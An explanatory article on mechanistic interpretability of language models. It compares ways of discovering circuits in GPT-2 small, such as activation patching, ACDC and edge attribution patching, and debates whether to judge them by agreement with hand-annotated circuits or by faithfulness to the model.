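# Faithfulness or agreement with annotated circuits: how to judge mechanistic explanations of language models

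## What a circuit is and how one is found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work is about circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model's internal computation that researchers claim carries out one narrow task, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers found early circuits through slow manual experiments. Since 2023 they have also had algorithms that search for circuits, but these often find different circuits from the manual experiments and from each other.

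### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over a mixture of what the stream holds there. A head "attends" to a token when it gives it a large weight. MLPs, or multi-layer perceptrons, transform each position on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

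Every component adds to the same stream, so the input to any one of them is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. This makes the model easy to treat as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) take the attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and draw an edge from one node to a later one because the first node's output is a term in the second node's input. Each node has an edge to every node downstream of it, so a head in layer 2 feeds an MLP in layer 11 directly. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges to one another. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input tokens to the logits.

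Researchers usually study circuits in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by current standards. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes, including the token input and the logits. Of the 32,491 edges between them, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. Heads receive so many because each has three separate inputs, and researchers count an edge into each. Two of these inputs, the query and the key, together determine where the head attends, and the third, the value, determines what it copies.

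Researchers can choose other nodes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) lists individual neurons and learned "features" as alternatives to whole heads and MLPs, and some researchers give each component a separate node at every token position. A finer graph allows a more precise explanation but requires a much larger search.

### Tasks, prompts and scores

A circuit is always defined relative to a task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov define a task as a set of paired prompts and a score. In each pair, the clean prompt elicits the behaviour being studied, and the corrupted prompt is a near copy in which the right answer changes or disappears. The score measures how strongly the model's output reflects the clean prompt rather than the corrupted one.

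*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most studied task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The score, called the logit difference, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's average score was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as likely as the other. To corrupt the prompt, one can replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that nothing in the prompt favors either of the first two names. Wang and colleagues instead replaced all the names with three unrelated ones.

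Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced the Greater-Than task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* The prompt is a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. Because there are so many correct answers, a logit difference between two tokens would be a poor measure. The task is instead scored by probability difference, which is the total probability on endings above 32 minus the total on endings of 32 and below. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on this measure. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so that a component that normally favours years after 32 now favours years after 01.

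The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects which components a patching experiment finds, because patching can only find components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives an IOI example in which the corrupted prompt differs only in that Mary does the giving. This experiment can't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, since that is true of both prompts. Changing all the names reveals more of the components involved. "The IOI circuit" therefore means the circuit for IOI relative to a particular contrast between prompts.

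### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into three forward passes, each a run of the model on one prompt. Researchers first run the model on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted prompt, storing the activations (the outputs of the model's internal components) each time. In the third pass, they run the clean prompt again but replace one component's output with its stored corrupted value, and let everything downstream compute as usual. If the logit difference collapses, the component mattered for the task. They then repeat the third pass for the next component.

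Researchers can also do the reverse and paste a clean value into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. The two methods can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If component C needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, corrupting A alone has no effect because B is enough, while restoring A alone brings the behaviour back. Researchers who only corrupt one component at a time will therefore tend to miss redundant components, which real models do contain.

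Patching an edge works the same way, except that the researcher replaces one term in the receiving node's input and leaves the others alone. In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, the input to node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

where the sum runs over all edges into $v$, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge the researcher keeps and 0 for an edge the researcher corrupts. Setting a single $i_{uv}$ to 0 tests one edge. Setting it to 0 for every edge outside a proposed circuit tests the whole circuit, since the clean prompt can then influence the answer only through the circuit's own edges. (In that second case $z_u$ need not equal the node's ordinary clean output, because some of the node's own inputs may be corrupt.)

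Ablation means overwriting a signal so that it no longer carries information about the task. The replacement value can come from the corrupted prompt or from other sources. The crudest method, zero ablation, sets the signal to zeros. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the signal's usual level. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the signal with its average over many prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts, such as which name a head is carrying, but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that the head is carrying a name. They averaged over their prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, to preserve the grammatical structure.

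Resampling ablation takes the replacement value from a different prompt, usually the corrupted one, so it amounts to ordinary activation patching. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer it, citing an argument that zeros and averages push the model into internal states it would never reach on real text, whereas a resampled value is at least one the model has produced.

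### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, which sends a head's corrupted value only to the receivers that the researcher chooses and keeps the other attention heads at their clean values. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads.

The team started with the direct path from each head to the logits, at the last position of the sentence. Only a few heads made much difference. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) cut the logit difference sharply. These heads, which the team called Name Mover Heads, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, the team multiplied a name's representation by each head's weights and looked at which tokens scored highest. The name was among the top five more than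 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Corrupting two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the opposite effect and *raised* the logit difference. These heads attend to names much as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong guesses. The model uses these heads on this task, but they make it worse at the task, so whether they belong in the circuit depends on what one thinks a circuit should be.

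The team next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By patching the paths into the Name Movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When those four were corrupted, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The team named them S-Inhibition Heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. They carry two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurred, and the positional signal has the larger effect. Tracing back through the values of the S-Inhibition Heads led the team to heads that detect the repetition. In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

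| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it, for use by the Induction Heads |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
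| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers fail |

The last row surprised the researchers. To check that they had missed nothing, they knocked out all three Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before now did the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors redundancy. They kept the eight strongest substitutes, using a 2% cutoff that they describe as arbitrary.

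The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With everything else mean-ablated, these heads preserve 87% of the model's logit difference. The analysis leaves the MLPs largely unexplained. Knocking out any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task, and the team did not investigate further.

The Greater-Than circuit came from the same kind of backward search but has a different structure. A few heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and pass it to the last four MLPs, which do the main computation by raising the probability of later years.

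Because both circuits were worked out in detail and published, later researchers use them as answer keys for testing automated methods. Circuits used this way are called annotated circuits (some papers say "reference" or "ground-truth" circuits).

### Two ways to automate the search

Conmy and colleagues noticed that the researchers in several manual studies had all chosen a task, chosen a graph, and then used patching to remove the parts of the graph the task did not need. They automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

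ACDC does not score a subgraph by logit difference, at least not in its recommended form. It uses the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the subgraph's probabilities $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has the advantages that it needs no list of right and wrong answers and that a subgraph cannot score better on it than the full model. A subgraph can easily do so on logit difference, for example by leaving out the Negative Name Movers, so a search for the highest logit difference will favor subgraphs that behave differently from the model.

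Write $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the current subgraph, in which every removed edge carries its corrupted value. At the start $H$ is the whole of $G$. The algorithm visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, removes the edge provisionally to get $H_{\text{new}}$, runs the model, and makes the removal permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

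Otherwise it puts the edge back. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit. The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision, and each test depends on which edges have already been removed. The order in which it visits the edges can therefore matter, and Conmy and colleagues found that it did in one of their experiments.

On Greater-Than, one ACDC run kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, and the manual study had also found all 68. On IOI, a run with $\tau = 0.0575$ returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues listed. It missed the two negative heads, which appeared only at much lower thresholds. A run with $\tau$ near 0.004 kept 443 edges and included both negative heads, along with several heads that are not in the manual circuit.

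This method is slow because each test needs a forward pass. A full sweep of GPT-2 small takes tens of thousands of passes, and larger models have both more edges and slower passes. Nanda's attribution patching avoids this by using a gradient to estimate the result of each patch instead of running it. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP).

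EAP treats the score as if it were a straight-line function of each edge's signal. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, with $M$ the score on the clean prompt, the estimated change from corrupting that edge is

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M$$

The first factor is how much the signal on the edge would change. The second is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the input of $v$. Because that input is a sum, a small change has the same effect whichever term it comes through, so one gradient serves all the edges into that input. However many edges the model has, each pair of prompts needs only one forward pass on the corrupted prompt to get every $z'_u$, one on the clean prompt to get every $z_u$, and one backward pass to get all the gradients. EAP then averages over the prompt pairs, ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimates,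 and keeps the top $k$.

Ranking edges by the absolute value of their estimated effects keeps important edges whether they raise or lower the score. Edges from the Name Movers tend to get negative estimates, because corrupting them lowers the score, and edges from the Negative Name Movers tend to get positive ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov point out that selecting only the edges that help would produce a circuit with a better score, but would leave out components that matter precisely because they lower the score.

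How good is the straight-line estimate? Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and the match was loose: the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, and overstated them roughly twofold. EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its score. On the clean prompt, with nothing ablated, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, its gradient vanishes, and every edge would get an estimate of zero. (A later variant, EAP-IG, gets round this by averaging gradients over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.)

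ACDC measures each edge's actual effect after it has already removed some of the model's other edges, while EAP estimates each edge's effect with the rest of the model intact. There is therefore little reason to expect them to return the same circuit. When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC and EAP-IG on a text-copying task in the Pythia family of small models, between 28% and 60% of the edges chosen by either method were chosen by both. There are many other discovery methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares software libraries against a list of thirteen discovery algorithms.

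When two methods return different circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, one way to judge between them is to count how many of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads each circuit contains. Another is to ablate everything outside each circuit and see which circuit still completes the sentences the way the full model does. A third is to try both methods on another model, built to contain a known circuit.

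## The case for agreement with annotated circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. They checked whether the method finds the subgraph that corresponds to the algorithm the network uses, and whether it leaves out components that take no part in the behaviour. A fair test has to check both, because a method could meet the first criterion by returning the whole model, or the second by returning a single correct edge and missing nearly all of the algorithm.

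Conmy and colleagues therefore treated circuit discovery as a classification problem. A discovery method labels every edge in the model as inside or outside the circuit, and they count the labels that differ from the published circuit, which they treat as correct.

### Scoring a circuit against an answer key

Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, of which 40 are in the annotated circuit. A method returns 50 edges, and 30 of them are correct. It has missed 10 edges, wrongly included 20, and correctly left out 940.

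| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of the annotated edges that the method returned | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | Share of all the other edges that the method returned | 20/960 = 0.021 |
| Precision | Share of the returned edges that are in the annotated circuit | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| Intersection over union | Edges in both circuits, divided by edges in either | 30/60 = 0.50 |

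All four numbers depend on how many edges the method returns, and every method has a setting that controls this, such as ACDC's threshold $\tau$ or the number $k$ of edges that EAP keeps. To avoid judging a method on a single setting, Conmy and colleagues ran each method at many settings and plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict settings give points near the bottom left of the plot, and lax settings give points near the top right. Between them, a good method's curve rises steeply towards the top left.

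The usual summary is the area under this curve, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. For a method that ranks all the edges, as EAP does, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside the circuit. ACDC doesn't rank edges but produces a separate subgraph at each threshold, and each subgraph gives one point. Conmy and colleagues therefore joined the best of these points pessimistically, counting no further correct edges until the next point.

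Most edges in a model are irrelevant to any one task, which makes the ROC figure look better than it should. Suppose the model in the example had another 9,000 irrelevant edges and the method left out every one. Recall, precision and intersection over union would stay the same, but the false-positive rate would fall from 0.021 to 0.002, even though the method returned exactly the same circuit.

The IOI circuit contains so few of GPT-2 small's edges that a method can score a high area under the ROC curve and still return more wrong edges than right ones. In the version that Conmy and colleagues used, the circuit has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. A method that finds 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 5% is guaranteed an area of at least 0.855, even with pessimistic joining. But it also returns nearly 1,600 edges from outside the circuit, so its precision is 37%.

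Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, where they tested methods on models built to contain known circuits. The true circuit typically made up 5.7% of a model's edges. They trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, and its median ROC area was 0.946. When they allowed it no more edges than the true circuit had, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall 0.46. ACDC and EAP had higher precision and recall, despite slightly lower ROC areas. The ranking also depended on how they drew the curve. They mainly compared methods at ten fixed circuit sizes, but when they used every available threshold, ACDC moved to the top.

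Biologists who infer gene networks also predict edges in a sparse graph. According to *Evaluating Pruning Methods in Gene Network Inference* (2019), they commonly plot both precision-recall and ROC curves. Early work on circuits relied mainly on the area under the ROC curve, so its results are best read with the imbalance between present and absent edges in mind.

### What the methods recovered

To score edges, Conmy and colleagues first had to turn the published circuits into lists of edges. The IOI circuit was published as a diagram of connected classes of heads, so they connected every head in one class to every head in the next, then added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. The published Greater-Than circuit let every earlier layer feed the queries of the middle heads. Those connections alone would have made up more than half of the edges,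 so as a compromise Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLPs.

They got 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for Greater-Than, and 37 for a third task called Docstring, in which a four-layer model completes the argument names in Python documentation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built edge lists from the same three published circuits and got 963, 235 and 24 edges. Which edges count as correct therefore depends partly on who does the conversion.

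In their abstract, Conmy and colleagues highlight the Greater-Than run in which ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the manual circuit and together covering all five of its component types. Measured against the 262-edge list, this is perfect precision with a recall of about 26%. The result comes from a single run at one threshold, with probability difference used to decide which edges to remove. Over the full range of thresholds, ACDC's ROC area with that score was only 0.461, worse than guessing. Someone studying a new task would not know which threshold to pick, so the area is the better guide to how ACDC would have done in practice.

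Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older pruning methods. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, trading off preserving the behaviour against keeping the circuit small. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. The table gives the areas under the edge-level ROC curves when the ablated edges carried values from corrupted prompts.

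| Task | Score used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

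With KL divergence, ACDC came first on all three tasks. With the tasks' own scores it came last on two of them. Replacing the corrupted values with zeros also hurt it: its area on IOI fell to 0.539 even with KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC was competitive but not robust. (Their test set also included two small compiled models, on which ACDC did badly with corrupted values and perfectly with zeros.)

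Syed and colleagues ran the same test on EAP later in 2023. EAP had the largest ROC area on two of the three tasks, ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the other, and EAP was ahead on average. This surprised them because EAP only loosely approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. EAP may have done better because, unlike ACDC, it assesses each edge with the rest of the model intact, as people mostly do when they patch by hand. If so, part of its lead came from resembling the annotators' procedure. The ROC areas can't confirm or rule out this conjecture.

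On IOI, only six edges from outside the annotated circuit had EAP scores (estimated effects) larger than 0.25 in either direction, so a large score was a good sign that an edge belonged to the circuit. A small score was much weaker evidence that an edge did not belong, because edges from the Induction, S-Inhibition, Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads had scores centred on zero, although all of these heads are in the circuit.

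By 2024 the three tasks had become a standard test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), O'Neill and Bui used it to evaluate a method that involves no ablation. They trained a small network to compress the outputs of the attention heads into discrete codes, using about ten prompts, half of which had no clear right answer. They selected the heads whose codes appeared only on the prompts where the model could do the task. Their method beat ACDC on every comparison except the edges of the Docstring circuit. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They counted a component as found if the circuit contained at least one of its edges, and got a slightly larger area than ACDC on IOI and a slightly smaller one on Greater-Than.

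Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported the highest figure, an average ROC area of 97% over the three tasks, in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. Contextual decomposition splits an attention head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that average, then carries the two parts forward separately through each later layer using fixed algebraic rules. The head's relevance to a later component is the size of the part that came from the head's deviation, divided by the size of everything else at that component. Hsu and colleagues repeatedly selected the most relevant heads, starting from the output and working back. The search took seconds, where ACDC often took hours.

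That 97% refers to heads, so it isn't directly comparable with the edge figures in the table. The annotated IOI circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads but only about 3% of its edges, and a method can pick the right heads without identifying the connections between them. For Greater-Than, Hsu and colleagues kept all the MLPs in place and scored only the eight annotated heads, although the MLPs do the main computation on that task.

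### Why agreement might be the right test

The main argument for the criterion is that an explanation of a mechanism should name the right parts, and matching the model's output doesn't guarantee this. Conmy and colleagues built a toy one-layer model in which an MLP responds if either of two heads is active, then ran ACDC on a prompt where both are. ACDC kept only one head, because one was enough to leave the output unchanged. The resulting circuit gives the right output on that prompt but leaves out half of the mechanism. Comparing it with an annotated circuit that lists both heads reveals the omission. Trained models also contain this kind of redundancy, such as the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit.

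Negative components provide similar evidence from a real model. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with logit difference, it never recovered the Negative Name Mover Heads at any threshold. Those circuits would look excellent if judged by logit difference alone, but comparing them with the annotation shows that they are missing components the model uses. Later, O'Neill and Bui found the negative heads with their codes, and Hsu and colleagues found them because their relevance measure ignores whether a contribution helps or hurts. Hsu and colleagues credit their high ROC area to finding the negative and backup heads.

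Annotated circuits also provide a check that is independent of the metric the search optimizes. ACDC removes edges so as to keep the KL divergence low, so a low KL divergence at the end partly shows that the search did what it was designed to do. New prompts guard against overfitting to particular sentences, but they don't help if the search has exploited some quirk of ablation itself. In *MechRL*, a reinforcement-learning agent prunes edges and earns a reward for small, faithful circuits. Khadka points out that such an agent might find circuits that earn the reward without reflecting the mechanism, and therefore checked the circuits against components that people had found, since the reward had played no part in choosing those. On six tasks that the agent had not trained on, its circuits contained 7 of 7 published components for gendered pronouns, 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement, 7 of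 8 for acronyms, and all the published components for the other three tasks.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look because they measure only recall, and the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, enough to include a dozen published components along with many others. The pronoun circuit also isn't fully independent of automated methods. Conmy and colleagues mention that the researchers who mapped it used ACDC, although those researchers then checked the result by looking at attention patterns and patching individual paths. The argument works best for circuits like IOI, which people found before the automated methods existed. Even there, the annotators relied on patching, so their annotation is independent of the score an automated method optimises but not of patching itself.

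Annotations also include explanations of what each part of a circuit does. ACDC and its successors automate only the search for a subgraph, so a person still has to work out what the parts do. Wang and colleagues had already done this for IOI, so when an automated method returns an edge from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover, researchers already know what that edge is for. A faithfulness score alone doesn't provide that explanation.

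Disagreements with an annotated circuit are easier to investigate because people already understand the circuit. On Docstring, ACDC returned a head, 1.0, that was not in the original eight-head manual circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak, who had found that circuit, later added the same head because it improved the circuit's performance. ACDC also left out three of the manual circuit's heads. Two of them, 0.2 and 0.4, turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used. The third, 1.2, plays a supporting role, and ACDC did include it in larger circuits. A single overlap score would have counted all four differences as errors, but researchers could work out which side was wrong in each case.

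Agreement with annotated circuits would mean little if the annotations were arbitrary, but there is some evidence that they are not. Geng and colleagues ran the published IOI circuit with all edges outside it carrying values from different prompts, and it gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of held-out prompts. They then replaced some of the annotated components with outside ones, keeping the circuit the same size, and the circuits generally did worse as more components were replaced. The annotated components as a group therefore matter to the behaviour. The experiment can't show that each of the 963 edges matters, and because it is itself an ablation test, someone who distrusts faithfulness scores can't rely on it much.

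### The answer key's known weaknesses

The researchers who introduced and used this test acknowledged its limits. Conmy and colleagues wrote that the published circuits probably include edges that don't matter and miss some that matter more. The people who assembled these circuits often reported that their own understanding was incomplete, and a circuit of 1,041 edges gives many chances for error. Heimersheim and Janiak never tested part of the Docstring list because they lacked the software to ablate individual edges, so they only suggested which connections were most important. Bhaskar and colleagues added that people who reverse-engineer circuits ablate one thing at a time and don't consider how ablations interact, so the result may not be the best circuit even when each step is sound. Hsu and colleagues called the manual circuits an "imperfect reference standard".

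Errors in annotated circuits can persist after they are found. Conmy and colleagues had dropped heads 0.2 and 0.4 from their Docstring list as irrelevant, but the list that Hsu and colleagues used the following year still included both, so contextual decomposition scored lower for leaving them out. The list has only eight heads, so two wrong entries can change the score considerably. Syed and colleagues describe the imperfections as noise in the measurement, which is fair if the errors are random. If the errors come from the way people patch, they will favour methods that patch in a similar way. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the annotations are accurate enough to use as an answer key.

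Another limitation, which Syed and colleagues name, is that researchers can measure agreement only on tasks whose circuits have already been worked out. Better annotation of the existing tasks would not remove this limitation. The same three tasks recur across papers because few other tasks have a published circuit. Khadka used GPT-2 small because it is the model for which component-level circuits exist. Even so, one of Khadka's seven held-out test tasks, recalling a country's capital, had no published sparse circuit, so Khadka could report how faithful the agent's circuit was but not whether its components agreed with a known circuit.

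## The case for faithfulness

Khadka could measure the faithfulness of the capital-city circuit without a published circuit to compare it with, because the test needs only the model and some prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue that faithfulness would be the right test even if every task had an annotated circuit. People study a circuit because it is simpler than the model, and they hope that what they learn about it also holds for the model. If the circuit behaves differently from the model, they have no grounds for that hope, no matter how many of the right heads it contains.

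Researchers can also test faithfulness on tasks that nobody has studied before and on models too large to analyze by hand.

### The circuit as a stand-in for the model

Hanna and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on a different kind of simplification, from *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. They then compressed one attention head's queries and keys to a few dimensions, as researchers often do to visualise them, and ran the model with the compressed versions. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplification,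 which forced the head to attend to a single token, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Anyone who studied only the simplified models would have misjudged how the original generalises.

Friedman and colleagues simplified what an attention head computes instead of cutting edges, so their result applies to circuits only by analogy. It also supports a stricter requirement than Hanna and colleagues set, because a simplified version that matches the model on one set of prompts may not match it on another.

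Jacovi and Goldberg had already drawn a related distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They separate plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A system that learns to imitate human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they need not reflect how the model reached its answer. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. They also rule out testing against human-provided correct answers, because these bring in people's ideas about what the model ought to do.

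By this standard, an answer key compiled by people looks suspect, but the objection only partly applies to annotated circuits. Wang and colleagues selected heads by patching them, so a head that looked sensible but had no effect would not have been included. They used their own judgement to decide where to stop searching and which heads to group together.

Jacovi and Goldberg also mean more by "faithfulness" than circuit researchers do. They want an explanation to match the model's reasoning, whereas the circuit test compares only outputs. Matching outputs show matching reasoning only if we assume that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions researchers rely on, without defending it. The assumption is somewhat safer for circuits, which use the model's own weights, but ablation can activate dormant components, such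 as the Backup Name Movers. The problem remains unsolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### How to measure it

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. A circuit that contains every edge gives an ordinary clean run, and one that contains none gives an ordinary corrupted run. These two extremes provide a scale. If the full model averages $b$ on the clean prompts and $b'$ on the corrupted ones, and the circuit averages $m$, then

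$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

On the IOI prompts that Hanna and colleagues used, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit that averages 3.00 has a faithfulness of (3.00 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or about 79%.

The best faithfulness score is 1. A circuit without the Negative Name Movers can score above 1, but then it also fails to match the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore report "unfaithfulness", the distance from 1 in either direction.

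The same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. In the Gender-Bias task, the model continues prompts such as "The nurse said that", and the metric is the logit of the stereotypical pronoun minus the logit of the other one. The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", which pushes the model strongly towards "he". The metric averages 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between the pronouns would average 0, which covers 3.22 of the 4.10 between those two averages, again about 79%. The IOI circuit with that percentage keeps most of the model's preference for the right name, while this one would have lost the bias it was supposed to explain.

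### An early test without an answer key

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared discovery methods this way as well as against published circuits. They used induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. For example, the model should predict "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". Their model had two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs, and only 305 edges. They took 40 passages of 300 tokens from web text and measured the KL divergence between model and circuit only at the points where a pair of tokens recurred.

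Conmy and colleagues plotted each circuit's KL divergence on held-out text against its number of edges. A low divergence suggests that the circuit contains the mechanism, and having few edges suggests that it contains little else. Above 20 edges, ACDC had a slight advantage over Subnetwork Probing and HISP. They said that this comparison measures indirectly whether a method finds the right mechanism, but doesn't depend on earlier researchers having identified their circuits correctly.

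They also added a control, citing Jacovi and Goldberg's concern about explanations that don't reflect a model's reasoning. They shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroyed the model's ability to do induction, and then had each method search the broken model for a circuit that reproduced the original's behaviour. A trustworthy method should fail, since the broken model has no induction mechanism to find. All the methods did much better on the intact model. But when ablated edges were set to zero, HISP and Subnetwork Probing also had some success on the broken one, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. A flexible enough search can therefore raise its score without finding a mechanism, and a control like this helps to show how far to trust the score.

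### What a faithful circuit can leave out

The whole model would get a perfect faithfulness score, so a high score alone doesn't show that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. It also doesn't show that the circuit contains every part the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two more criteria, minimality to address the first problem and completeness to address the second.

ACDC's circuit for the toy model with two interchangeable heads was faithful but contained only one of them. To expose the omission, one can knock out that head in both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through the other head. In general, if $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model, the circuit is complete if

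$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components. In other words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after identical damage.

No one can check every set, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the difference. The IOI circuit did well on the random sets and the classes, but the greedy search found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them. The IOI circuit, the best-known annotated circuit, is therefore incomplete by the strictest of these tests.

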